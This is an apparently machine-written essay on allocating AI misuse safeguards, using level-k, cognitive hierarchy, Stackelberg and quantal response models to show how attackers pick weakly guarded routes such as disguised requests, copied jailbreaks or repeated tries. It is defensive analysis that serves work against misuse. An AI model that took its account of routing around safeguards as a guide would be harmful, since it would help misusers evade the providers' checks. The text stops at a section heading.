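# Allocating AI safeguards against misusers who differ in strategic sophistication

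## The provider's problem and the attackers it faces

AI providers, the companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems to the public, try to keep a small number of users from getting help with serious harm. A provider cannot guard against everything at full strength, because its reviewers have limited time and every automatic check uses computing power and sometimes blocks an honest question. So the provider has to choose where to put its defences, and a good choice depends on whom it is trying to stop.

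Some misusers ask outright for what they want, while others study the defences first and pick the weakest way in. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually assumes that opponents reason perfectly. Behavioural game theory instead models people who reason only a few steps ahead. Level-k models, in which each player thinks one step further than the opponent they imagine, are among the most prominent.

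### What the provider has to divide

Misuse here means deliberate misuse. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to intentionally cause harm. It defines a safeguard as a protective measure against harm from an AI system, and jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts designed to get past safeguards and draw out harmful content.

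Misuse includes more than jailbreaking. Someone who plainly asks an AI system for help with a fraud, and gets it, has misused the system without any trick. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test for AI systems, relies on this distinction. Testers submit a harmful request unaltered, then transform the same request with an adversarial technique such as role-play or encoding, and measure whether the system behaves worse the second time. A provider needs both results because some of its customers make harmful requests plainly and others use adversarial techniques.

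The AI Security Institute, a British government body, divides safeguards into three kinds in its guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour from the model, access safeguards keep misusers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical provider that uses all three. The provider trains its model to refuse, and it runs classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless) on every request and on the answers. It also checks identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and has people review the worst incidents.

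These measures use different limited resources. Classifiers use computing power and may slow each answer down, while human review takes up reviewers' time. Identity checks frustrate honest customers, some of whom will go elsewhere. Nearly every measure that stops more attackers also blocks more legitimate requests, so the provider's tolerance for wrong refusals is a limited resource too.

A safeguard policy is the provider's rule for dividing these defences among routes, users and kinds of request. A route is a general way of seeking harmful help that the provider can guard more or less heavily, such as asking outright or putting the request inside a story. Coverage is the probability that the safeguards stop an attempt on a given route. The allocation problem is to choose coverage for every route, within the budgets, so that the attackers who get through do as little harm as possible.

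Police and transport authorities have long faced the same kind of problem. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose adapting to AI safety the models that the US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used to schedule patrols. In those models, a defender has fewer patrols than places to protect, and an attacker picks one place to strike. For each place, the models specify what the attacker and the defender each get if it is covered and if it is not. Kim and colleagues apply this to allocating reviewers across subjects such as medicine, law and coding, where failures differ in how often they happen and how much they matter. Their AI applications are still proposals. Routes to misuse are also harder to list than airport terminals, because attackers keep inventing new ones.

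### Payoffs, best responses and chance

The following example uses invented figures, and later sections return to it. Suppose an attacker can take one of two routes. On the direct route, the attacker asks outright, and success is worth 10 to them. On the indirect route, the attacker disguises the aim of the request, which takes longer and tends to produce a less usable answer, so success is worth only 6. A stopped attempt is worth nothing. These numbers are payoffs, meaning the value of an outcome to one of the players. For simplicity, the provider loses exactly what the attacker gains.

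The provider has a total of 100 per cent coverage to divide between the direct and indirect routes. For example, it can stop everything on the direct route and nothing on the indirect one, or half on each. The 100 per cent limit represents all its budgets combined, including the one for wrong refusals.

An attacker's expected payoff on a route is the value of success multiplied by the chance of getting through:

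expected payoff = value of success × (1 − coverage)

If the provider splits its coverage evenly, the attacker's expected payoff is 10 × 0.5 = 5 from the direct route and 6 × 0.5 = 3 from the indirect route. A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player is doing, so the attacker's best response here is to ask outright. If the provider moves all its coverage to the direct route, the best response becomes the indirect route, which is now worth 6.

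Coverage of 50 per cent implies random selection. The provider might send a random half of the conversations on a route to a reviewer. This is a randomised policy, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. It is meant to prevent attackers from memorising a pattern of checks or timing their attempts around it. Kim and colleagues, writing about audits of training data, point out that even a small leak about a fixed pattern of checks can let an attacker exploit it.

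A classifier that catches half of all attempts also gives 50 per cent coverage, but its misses may not be random in the same way. If it misses a particular wording once, it may well miss it again. The formula treats the two cases alike, which is reasonable for a single attempt but much less so for an attacker who tries again.

### Four things that pass for sophistication

Providers already describe the attackers they worry about, though seldom in terms of strategic sophistication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon's policy describes a person who is not an expert in the subject, and Google DeepMind's describes actors with low to medium resources. Magic, a developer of coding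 models, is unusually specific and describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Several policies don't describe a specific attacker. None of the passages Zhang reproduces mentions what the attacker expects the provider to do.

That omission is easy to miss because the word "sophisticated" covers at least four different things.

Technical skill is knowledge of the harmful subject or of AI systems. Effort is how much time an attacker is willing to spend and how many attempts they are willing to make. Clymer and colleagues measure it by recording how many harmful requests a tester gets answered for each amount of time spent evading safeguards. Resources are money, staff, equipment and accounts. Strategic sophistication is how far an attacker reasons about what the provider will do. The four often occur together, as in an intelligence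 service, but an attacker can have some without the others.

A trained chemist who is missing one step of a dangerous procedure might ask for it in plain words, get a refusal, and give up. This chemist is highly skilled but has not thought about the safeguards at all. A provider that ranked its users by expertise would expect the chemist to be much harder to stop.

An attacker who has no special knowledge and relies only on effort might send the same refused request every evening with a few words changed. Such persistence can work. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites developers' own figures, in which attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time. These figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI system reads, so they do not give the success rate of users who try to jailbreak a chatbot. They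 do show how repetition raises an attacker's chances. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7 per cent on each would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

Attackers can also have resources but lack the relevant skill. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a suspected Chinese group that already held stolen credentials for a cloud service. The group asked Google's Gemini model for help at several stages of its attacks, and was particularly interested in systems it seemed not to know well, including cloud infrastructure. It probably lacked skill only in specific areas, since nothing in the account suggests that it was unskilled in general. Attackers can also pay to fill such gaps. Google Cloud describes an underground trade around jailbreaks, with malicious AI services appearing in illicit marketplaces.

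An attacker can be strategically sophisticated without much skill or many resources. Someone with one free account, no training and an hour to spare might guess which kind of request the reviewers watch most closely, and begin with another kind.

In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) call an agent nonstrategic if its behavior never changes when the other players' payoffs change and its own stay the same. A strategic agent must also take some account of its own payoffs, which rules out people who react to others for no purpose. Suppose a new law fines the provider heavily for harm done through the direct route. A strategic attacker may foresee that the provider will move reviewers there and choose another route, while a level-0 attacker, who has no model of the provider, carries on as before.

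The hardest case to classify is the novice who copies someone else's jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues warn that people with no harmful purpose may find and share jailbreaks, including universal ones that work on almost any question, and that novices may then use them. The attempt looks ingenious in the provider's logs, but the novice may have little skill and no idea how the safeguards work.

Existing scales do not treat an attacker's reasoning about the provider as a separate trait. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The scheme separates traits that a single label would merge, so it can describe a small extremist cell that is poor but knowledgeable and patient. But none of the six attributes covers reasoning about the provider, and the ability to get past safeguards falls under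 technical sophistication. That may be good enough for estimating how much damage an attacker could do. It is inadequate for dividing safeguards because it leaves out the one trait that determines whether the attacker will move when the safeguards move.

A provider also can't safely assume that a person's strategic sophistication is fixed. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), a study of how people play simple games, allows a player's depth of reasoning, or the amount of noise in their choices, to vary with the game. Attackers may vary in a similar way. They could think hard about a safeguard they can see but not at all about one they haven't noticed.

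### Why the mix matters

In the two-route example, suppose there are only two kinds of attackers. Naive attackers always ask outright, while strategic attackers respond to the safeguard policy by taking whichever route is worth more to them. The strategic share of the population is q.

The typical attempt a provider sees is a direct request, so it may put all its coverage on direct requests. Naive attackers then get nothing, while each strategic attacker takes the uncovered indirect route and gets 6. The average loss per attacker is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 if q is 20 per cent, and 4.8 if q is 80 per cent.

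A provider that fears only strategic attackers will instead set coverage at 62.5 per cent on the direct route and 37.5 per cent on the indirect one. Both routes are then worth 3.75 to an attacker, so neither is a better target. The provider loses 3.75 per attacker whatever the value of q. If 80 per cent of attackers are strategic, this loss is smaller than the loss from guarding the direct route alone. If only 20 per cent are, it is about three times as large, and all of the extra harm comes from people who asked directly and got through.

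The example also leaves out users who mean no harm, who in practice send most of the traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a provider adds a check aimed at the cleverest attackers that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest requests. The provider will turn away about 100 honest requests for every malicious one that arrives, whether or not the check catches it. Clymer and colleagues make the related point that safety evaluations can burden companies needlessly if every assumption in them is the most cautious one.

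Some evidence supports the opposite worry, that safeguards work against common attackers but fail against rare ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty governance mechanisms and finds that user-facing safeguards, such as output filters and rate limits, do well against casual or moderately sophisticated misuse. Against users with the resources of an intelligence service or a major criminal network, only three of the twenty mechanisms provide coverage. These results are ratings, and they grade attackers by capability, so they don't show how many failures come from better reasoning about the safeguards and how many from greater resources.

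To do better than guess, a provider has to find out how attackers reason about its safeguards. The patrol-scheduling models assume an attacker who observes the policy and responds to it perfectly. Kim and colleagues themselves call this a very strong adversary and suggest working out what a defender could achieve against weaker, more realistic attackers.

The provider also has to find out how many attackers there are of each kind. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, note that the likelihood of misuse depends on attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the AI system, and that these are hard to determine. People who misuse a system try to hide it, so the cases a provider sees are a skewed sample, presumably missing careful attackers most often.

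The provider also has to decide what to do if its answer to either question is wrong. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, observes that existing safeguards all rest on assumptions about attackers' resources and capabilities, and that these assumptions become less reliable as AI agents improve and spread. Assumptions about attackers' reasoning are at least as fragile, and the two possible mistakes lead to different losses. In the example, a provider that guards only the direct route because it believes q is 20 per cent, when it is actually 80 per cent, loses 1.05 more per attacker than it would have with the balanced split. A provider that makes the reverse mistake, and balances its coverage against a mostly naive population, loses 2.55 more per attacker than it would have by guarding the direct route alone.

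## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of reasoning

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe people who reason about what others will do for a few steps and then stop. Many real attackers probably fall between the naive attackers in the two-route example, who never think about the provider, and the strategic ones, who always find the better route. An attacker might guess that the provider watches plain requests most closely, and so begin with a disguised one, without asking whether the provider has foreseen that.

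In a Nash equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models keep the first condition for players above the lowest level, but drop the second. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) argue that players' beliefs are often wrong because people think they understand a game better than their opponents do.

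### Two ways to build the levels

Both models begin with a level-0 player, who does not reason about what the opponent will do. Most laboratory studies assume that a level-0 player picks every option with equal probability. A level-1 player believes the opponent is at level 0 and chooses the best response. The two models differ at level 2 and above.

In the level-k model, a player at level k believes that every opponent is at level k − 1. A level-2 player, for example, expects to meet only level-1 players.

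In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at level k believes that opponents are spread over all the lower levels, and has the right idea of their relative numbers. If f(h) is the true share of people at level h, a level-k player believes that the share at each level h below k is

f(h) ÷ [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

Suppose a population has equal numbers of players at levels 0, 1 and 2. A level-2 player then believes that half of all opponents are at level 0 and half at level 1, and overlooks other level-2 players. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overrate their own skill.

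The cognitive hierarchy model also needs the true shares. Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, which gives the share of people at level k as

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1), and τ (tau) is the average level in the population. They chose this formula because each further step requires all the earlier calculations plus a new one, so the ratio of f(k) to f(k − 1) should fall as k rises. If it falls in proportion to 1/k, the result is the Poisson formula. When τ is 1.5, about 22 per cent of people are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent higher.

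In the cognitive hierarchy model, players with a higher k have more accurate beliefs because they account for more of the population. A level-k player believes that everyone else is at level k-1, which is true of almost no one when k is high. Camerer and colleagues count this against the level-k model, although they report that it fits data about as well as their cognitive hierarchy model.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

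The best-known test is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a prize. No one can do well by guessing above 67, because the average cannot exceed 100. If everyone realises this, no one should guess above about 44, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit towards 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for everyone to guess 0.

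A level-0 player guesses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or about 33. In the level-k model, a level-2 player guesses two thirds of 33, or about 22, and a level-3 player about 15. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. They expect an average of 40 and guess about 27. A level-3 player guesses about 24, and players at higher levels guess only slightly lower, because they know that lower-level players' guesses raise the average.

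Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups, seated too far apart to talk. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (then about $13) per round. The average guess in the first round was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 (level 1) or 22 (level 2), with few in between, and no more than a tenth corresponded to level 3 or higher. The best possible guess was about 25, so someone who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps and guessed 22.

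Guesses fell from round to round, but people did not seem to be learning to reason more deeply. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. She proposes a simpler explanation, that people who aimed too high in one round aim lower in the next, and people who aimed too low aim higher. An observer who saw only the last round could easily mistake these learners for deep reasoners. A provider could make the same mistake about an attacker who has reached a weakly guarded route after several refusals.

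A player can also arrive at 22 without imagining a level-1 opponent. The player might rule out every guess above 67, assume that the others choose evenly from what is left, and take two thirds of the resulting average.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed an experiment to separate such explanations. Each of the 88 subjects played 16 different games, with changing partners and no feedback between games. In every game, each player had a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earned more the closer their guess came to the target multiplied by their partner's guess. For example, if a player may guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3, and the partner may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, a level-1 player takes the middle of the partner's range, 300, and guesses 390. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to guess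 420, and so guesses 546. A level-3 player guesses about 355. Over the 16 games, each way of reasoning produces a distinctive series of guesses.

Of the 88 subjects, 43 matched one of these series exactly in at least seven games, though they had hundreds of possible guesses each time. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. Using stricter statistical tests and records of which figures each person had looked up, Costa-Gomes and Crawford then reliably classified 55 people, with 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2 and only one at level 3. Another ten played the equilibrium, and one person responded best to what the other subjects actually did. The remaining 33 fitted none of the rules well enough to be classified. The researchers did not try to fit a level 0 rule.

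The estimated levels depend on which types of player a researcher allows for. In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) studied games in which each player has three options. They included a "worldly" type, who responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. According to Costa-Gomes and Crawford, this analysis found almost no one at level 2, whereas their earlier one, which left out the worldly type, had found many people there. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect the later result was wrong, because their own tests gave no sign of a sizeable worldly group.

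Camerer and colleagues estimated the average level of reasoning in groups instead of classifying individuals. In 24 sets of guessing-game data, the estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 but ranged from 0 to 4.9. In 60 other games, the median was 1.55, and half the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose value.

The results closest to the provider's problem come from 22 games in which, as in the two-route example, the equilibrium requires players to randomise. In these games, the cognitive hierarchy model fitted people's choices only a little better than equilibrium did. Camerer and colleagues also calculated what a player would have earned by best responding to each model's forecast, with the cognitive hierarchy model's average level estimated from other games. A player using the cognitive hierarchy forecast would have captured 35 per cent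 of the possible gain over what people actually earned, while one using the equilibrium forecast would have earned slightly less than people did. The earnings measure is more useful to a provider because the provider will act on the forecast.

### The two routes, level by level

In the two-route example, A is the direct route and B is the indirect route. The provider covers A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c. An attacker's expected payoff is 10 × (1 − c) from A and 6 × c from B. Each side acts without seeing the other's choice.

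The model needs a level 0 for both the attackers and the provider. Suppose that level-0 attackers take A 90 per cent of the time, because most people think first of asking outright, and that a level-0 provider divides its coverage evenly, so c is 0.5.

A level-1 attacker expects even coverage and so takes A (5 against 3). A level-1 provider expects nine attackers in ten on route A, and its expected loss per attacker is

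0.9 × 10 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × 6 × c = 9 − 8.4c

The loss falls as c rises, so the provider covers A fully.

Two thresholds determine the choices at all later levels. An attacker prefers A if they expect its coverage to be below 62.5 per cent. A provider does best by putting all its coverage on A if it expects more than 37.5 per cent of attackers to choose A.

A level-2 attacker in the level-k model expects a level-1 provider to cover A fully, and so takes B.

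In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5, a level-2 attacker is less certain how the single provider thinks, and assigns a 40 per cent chance that it is level-0 and a 60 per cent chance that it is level-1. Expected coverage on route A is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Route A is then worth 2 and route B is worth 4.8, so this attacker also takes B.

The result depends on the average level, τ. The level-2 attacker expects coverage of (0.5 + τ) ÷ (1 + τ) on route A, which exceeds 62.5 per cent only if τ is above one third. Below that value, more than 70 per cent of the population is at level 0, so the level-2 attacker thinks the provider has probably divided its coverage evenly and stays on A.

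The table continues the calculation to level 5, with an average level of 1.5.

| Level | Share of people | Attacker, level-k | Provider, level-k | Attacker, cognitive hierarchy | Provider, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | A, 90% of the time | half on each | A, 90% of the time | half on each |
| 1 | 33% | A | all on A | A | all on A |
| 2 | 25% | B | all on A | B | all on A |
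| 3 | 13% | B | all on B | B | all on A |
| 4 | 5% | A | all on B | B | all on A |
| 5 | 1% | A | all on A | B | all on A |

The level-k choices repeat every four levels. A level-4 attacker takes the direct route, as a level-1 attacker does, but after much more thought. Camerer and colleagues found similar flips in a market-entry game and thought them implausible. The cognitive hierarchy choices settle because attackers at every level from 2 to 5 still believe that most providers guard A.

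If attackers follow the Poisson shares, 54 per cent of them take route A, the obvious route, under the cognitive hierarchy model and 60 per cent do under the level-k model. In the Nash equilibrium, only 37.5 per cent do. The two models of limited reasoning therefore give the provider similar forecasts here.

These attackers respond to a provider they imagine, unlike the strategic attackers counted by q, who respond to the actual safeguard policy. If the provider had secretly put all its coverage on B, a level-2 attacker would still try B and fail.

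### Where the reasoning starts and stops

The predicted behavior at every level above 0 depends on how level-0 players are assumed to behave, so a researcher who can choose that behavior freely can produce many different predictions. Wolff (2017) notes that level-k models assume level-0 players exist only in the minds of other players. Researchers therefore can't check the assumed behavior by looking for level-0 players.

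Wolff studies hide-and-seek games, which resemble the contest between attackers and a provider. One player hides something in one of four places and the other searches one of them. In equilibrium, both players choose each place with 25 per cent probability. In experiments, hiders and seekers both favour the same central place, seekers even more than hiders, so seekers win more often than they would in equilibrium. If level-0 players chose evenly, a level-1 seeker would find all four places equally good, so the model can explain the pattern only if level-0 players are drawn to some places by their labels or positions. The researcher has to decide which places those are.

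In the two-route example, some errors about level 0 change the choices at higher levels, but others don't. If level-0 attackers choose a route by tossing a coin, half of them take A. That is still above the 37.5 per cent threshold, so the level-1 provider and the level-2 attacker choose as before. Their choices also stay the same if level-0 attackers pick each route in proportion to what success there is worth, a rule that some risk analysts have used for terrorist targets, because 62.5 per cent of them would then take A.

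But if more than 62.5 per cent of level-0 attackers copy a jailbreak they found online that uses route B, a level-1 provider puts all its coverage on B, and a level-2 attacker chooses A. The assumption about the level-0 provider also matters. If attackers assume that this provider covers A with probability 0.7, a level-1 attacker expects a payoff of 3 from A and 4.2 from B, so it chooses B.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition of nonstrategic behaviour, which depends on whether a player reacts to changes in the other side's payoffs, excludes some candidates for level 0 but leaves many. In separate work, they dropped the assumption that a level-0 player chooses every option with equal probability. Their level-0 player is more likely to choose options with a simple attraction, such as the highest possible payoff or the least bad worst case. This change greatly improved the predictions of several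 models built on level-0 behaviour. It also supports modelling a level-0 attacker as more likely to choose route A, where success is worth more.

A provider has an advantage over the laboratory researcher because some attackers actually do ask without thinking about safeguards, and their requests appear in its logs. It can therefore roughly estimate the 90 per cent figure. The level-0 provider's behaviour is much harder to estimate, because attackers only imagine it.

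The choice of where reasoning stops also needs to be justified. Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes an objection by the game theorist Roger Myerson. A player who tries to predict an opponent will notice that the opponent is doing the same, which returns the player to the original problem. Myerson concludes that the player has to solve both sides' problems at once, as equilibrium analysis does.

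Wang treats the number of reasoning steps an opponent takes as uncertain. The player forms a probability distribution over what the opponent will do, allowing for the opponent's own analysis, and then chooses the action with the best expected result. Wang describes this as similar to a Bayesian version of level-k thinking, and applies it to a convoy that must choose a road while insurgents decide where to place bombs. He warns that a defender who assumes a perfectly rational opponent may miss better outcomes against a real one. Myerson's regress would be a serious problem for a provider whose attackers followed it to the end, but laboratory evidence suggests that few people get past the second step.

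### Does a person keep the same level?

Labeling each suspicious account with a level and guarding against it accordingly would work only if a person's level stayed much the same from one situation to another. In *The Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this by having the same people play two families of games. They found no correlation between a person's estimated levels in the two families, and someone who ranked above another person in the first was no more likely to do so in the second. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and separate tests of strategic reasoning were generally poor predictors of a person's level.

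This is strong evidence against treating a level of reasoning as a personal trait. A user who avoided the provider's checks when asking about computer intrusion might show no such foresight when asking about fraud.

The shares of the different levels in a population could still be stable while individuals move between them. Wolff quotes other researchers' argument that the estimated distribution tends to be stable across games. Camerer and colleagues offer some support: they used the average level estimated from four of their five data sets to forecast the fifth, and the forecasts were only slightly less accurate than a fit to that data set itself. However, their best single estimates of the average level for each data set ranged from 0.73 to 1.73, all above the one third at which the level-2 attacker in the example changes route.

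The simple models do less well in other tests of prediction. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared five families of models on games that people played once. They tested each model on choices that had not been used to fit it, because a flexible model can match old data closely and still predict new data badly. The most accurate of the five combined levels of reasoning with quantal response, a form of noisy choice. The Poisson model, which assumes error-free choices, was less accurate. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried variations of the best model and found a simpler, more accurate one, whose assumptions about players' beliefs came partly from the cognitive hierarchy model. It therefore seems worth keeping levels of reasoning but dropping the claim that everyone above level 0 always picks the best response.

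### From laboratory subjects to motivated attackers

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Attackers may have much more at stake, and there are signs that higher stakes lead people to think further ahead. Camerer and colleagues compared versions of a guessing game that paid $1 and $4 per person in each round, and the estimated average level was about twice as high in the $4 version.

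Training and self-selection also seem to affect people's level of reasoning. In the guessing games, Camerer and colleagues estimated an average level of 3.7 for game theorists, 3.0 for newspaper readers who had chosen to enter a contest and 2.8 for professional portfolio managers. Company chief executives averaged only 1.0, slightly below a group of 80-year-olds, so success in a demanding job does not imply a high level. Attackers, like the newspaper readers, have chosen to take part.

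In the cognitive hierarchy version of the example, about 80 per cent of attackers would take route B, the indirect route, if their average level were 3. Fewer than half would take it if the average were 1.5, the laboratory figure. A provider that relied on the laboratory figure could therefore badly underestimate the traffic on route B.

Attackers may also reason less deeply than experimental subjects. Experimenters explain the rules and payoffs, while an attacker has to guess what the provider checks for and how often. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data from games in which players had to infer hidden information from each other's choices and had an average level below 1. They suggest that the extra inference uses up working memory. They also report that people sometimes reason further when asked to state what they expect others to do. A refusal that explains the provider's rules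 might likewise prompt an attacker to think further about what the provider will do, although nobody in these studies tested that.

The experiments on first choices also deliberately prevented learning. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave participants no feedback so that they could observe reasoning alone. An attacker learns something about the safeguards from a refusal, so the levels measured in the laboratory are a better guide to first attempts than to later ones.

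There is little direct evidence from security settings. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 software and IT workers defend a small simulated network for 40 rounds against an attacking program that learned from its own rewards. Half of the participants also saw a cognitive hierarchy model's forecasts of where an attack might lead. The forecasts produced no statistically significant improvement, though the groups were too small to detect a modest one.

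Aref and colleagues assumed that the human defenders were at level 1 and the program was at level 0. They state that their results do not test cognitive hierarchy as a theory of how people play, or show that the participants worked out a level-1 best response. Their program also illustrates how loosely researchers now use the term level 0. It had no model of the defender, yet it could learn to leave a well-defended target alone. In a provider's logs, such an attacker would look like one who had reasoned about the defences.

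## Attackers who see the policy, and attackers who choose with error

Level-k attackers respond to a provider they imagine. In two rival accounts, attackers see the real safeguard policy. The attacker in a Stackelberg security game responds to it perfectly, while the attacker in the quantal response models that security researchers use sometimes picks a worse option. Researchers have tested both accounts on people playing attackers, and the US Coast Guard has used a quantal response model to schedule patrols.

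### A provider that commits first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other responds after seeing it. The attacker knows how likely the provider is to stop an attempt on each route, but not whether it will stop the next attempt. Similarly, a burglar who has watched a street for a month may know that a patrol passes on half of all nights, but not whether it will pass tonight.

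The patrol-scheduling models are Stackelberg games of this kind. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) calls such a contest a security game if covering a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The two-route example fits this definition, with the routes as targets.

The provider covers the direct route, A, with probability c and the indirect route, B, with probability 1 − c. An attacker who sees c takes whichever route is worth more, so the provider's best policy is the balanced split calculated earlier, c = 0.625, where it loses 3.75 per attacker.

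At that point the attacker is indifferent, so the model needs a rule for ties. The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker chooses a best response to any policy the defender might adopt, the defender adopts the policy that does best against those responses, and an indifferent attacker takes the option the defender prefers.

The tie-breaking rule makes no difference in the example because the provider loses 3.75 on either route. It matters when the attacker and provider value routes differently. Suppose a success on route B is still worth 6 to the attacker but harms the provider by only 2, because the answer is too vague to do much damage. At c = 0.625, the provider loses 3.75 if the attacker takes A and only 1.25 if the attacker takes B, as the rule assumes.

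Guo, Gan and colleagues (2019) describe the usual justification for assuming that an indifferent attacker makes the choice the defender prefers. The defender can often bring about that choice with a tiny change in the policy. If the provider raises c from 0.625 to 0.63, route A is worth 3.70 to the attacker and route B is worth 3.78. A perfect best responder then strictly prefers B, and the provider loses 1.26. Korzhyk and colleagues add that the assumption serves only to make the best policy well defined. Without it, the provider could always do slightly better by moving c a little closer to 0.625, but might do much worse if c reached 0.625.

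### When the attacker can't see

A provider doesn't usually publish its coverage rates, and an attacker might not bother to work them out. Korzhyk and colleagues ask what a defender should do if it doesn't know whether the attacker is observing its policy.

Commitment can change the best policy in games outside security. In one of their examples, a player who moves at the same time as the opponent gets a payoff of 1 in the only Nash equilibrium. If the player can publicly commit to choosing between two actions by coin toss, the opponent responds differently and the player gets 2.5 on average.

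This problem doesn't arise in many security games. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Stackelberg policy is also a Nash equilibrium policy if any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of that group. The defender can then use the same policy whether the attacker observes it or reasons correctly without observing it. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the original two-route example, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions are always the same.

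The proof assumes that the attacker strikes only one target. When an attacker can strike several at once, the Stackelberg policy is often not a Nash equilibrium policy. A misuser with two accounts could try both routes at the same time, so the single-target result may not apply to AI systems.

The attacker also needs to know less in the Stackelberg model. In a Nash equilibrium, an attacker has to know what the provider stands to lose to work out what the provider will do. An attacker who sees the policy needs to know only the coverage of each route and how much success on that route is worth to the attacker. The provider still has to know the attacker's payoffs.

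The model assumes that attackers see the policy and then choose the option with the highest payoff. Pita, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* that human adversaries may not choose that option.

### Better options more often, but not always

A quantal response model gives every option some chance of being chosen, with better options more likely. In the usual form, known as the logit, the probability that an attacker takes route i is

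e^(λ × Uᵢ) ÷ [the sum of e^(λ × Uⱼ) over all routes j]

Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from route i, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the attacker's choice depends on these payoffs. If λ is 0, the attacker picks every route with equal probability. As λ grows without limit, the attacker approaches a perfect best responder, who always picks a route with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the provider covers A with probability 0.8, so that A is worth 2 to the attacker and B is worth 4.8. If λ is 0.5, the two terms are e^1, or about 2.7, and e^2.4, or about 11. The attacker takes B about 80 per cent of the time. The provider's expected loss is

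0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.8, or about 4.25

A perfect best responder would cost it 4.8, and an attacker who chose at random would cost it 3.4.

With two routes, the prediction depends only on λ multiplied by the difference between the payoffs, so attackers choose the worse route less often when that difference is larger. A value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff and halving λ would leave the predictions unchanged, so a provider can't take a value of λ from an experiment and apply it to payoffs measured in other units.

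The defender's problem becomes harder to solve. More coverage on a route stops more attempts there but also changes how many attackers choose it, and the combined effect can have several low points. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, address this by guessing a value for the defender's payoff and checking whether any policy could reach it. They raise the guess if one can and lower it if none can, until the range of possible values is very narrow. Only the attacker makes errors in their model, because the defender has software to calculate its policy.

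For λ = 0.5, the best coverage of A in the original example is about 66 per cent, and the provider loses 3.72. This is only slightly less than the 3.75 it would lose by ignoring attackers' errors and covering A at 62.5 per cent.

Errors matter much more in the version where the provider loses only 2 when an attack on route B succeeds. There, the Stackelberg solution relied on making B slightly more attractive than A to send every attacker to B. At c = 0.63, an attacker with λ = 0.5 takes B only 51 per cent of the time, and the provider loses about 2.5 instead of the 1.26 it expected. The provider would do better to raise coverage of A to about 83 per cent, which makes B clearly more attractive and cuts the loss to about 1.7.

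### Eight gates and three guards

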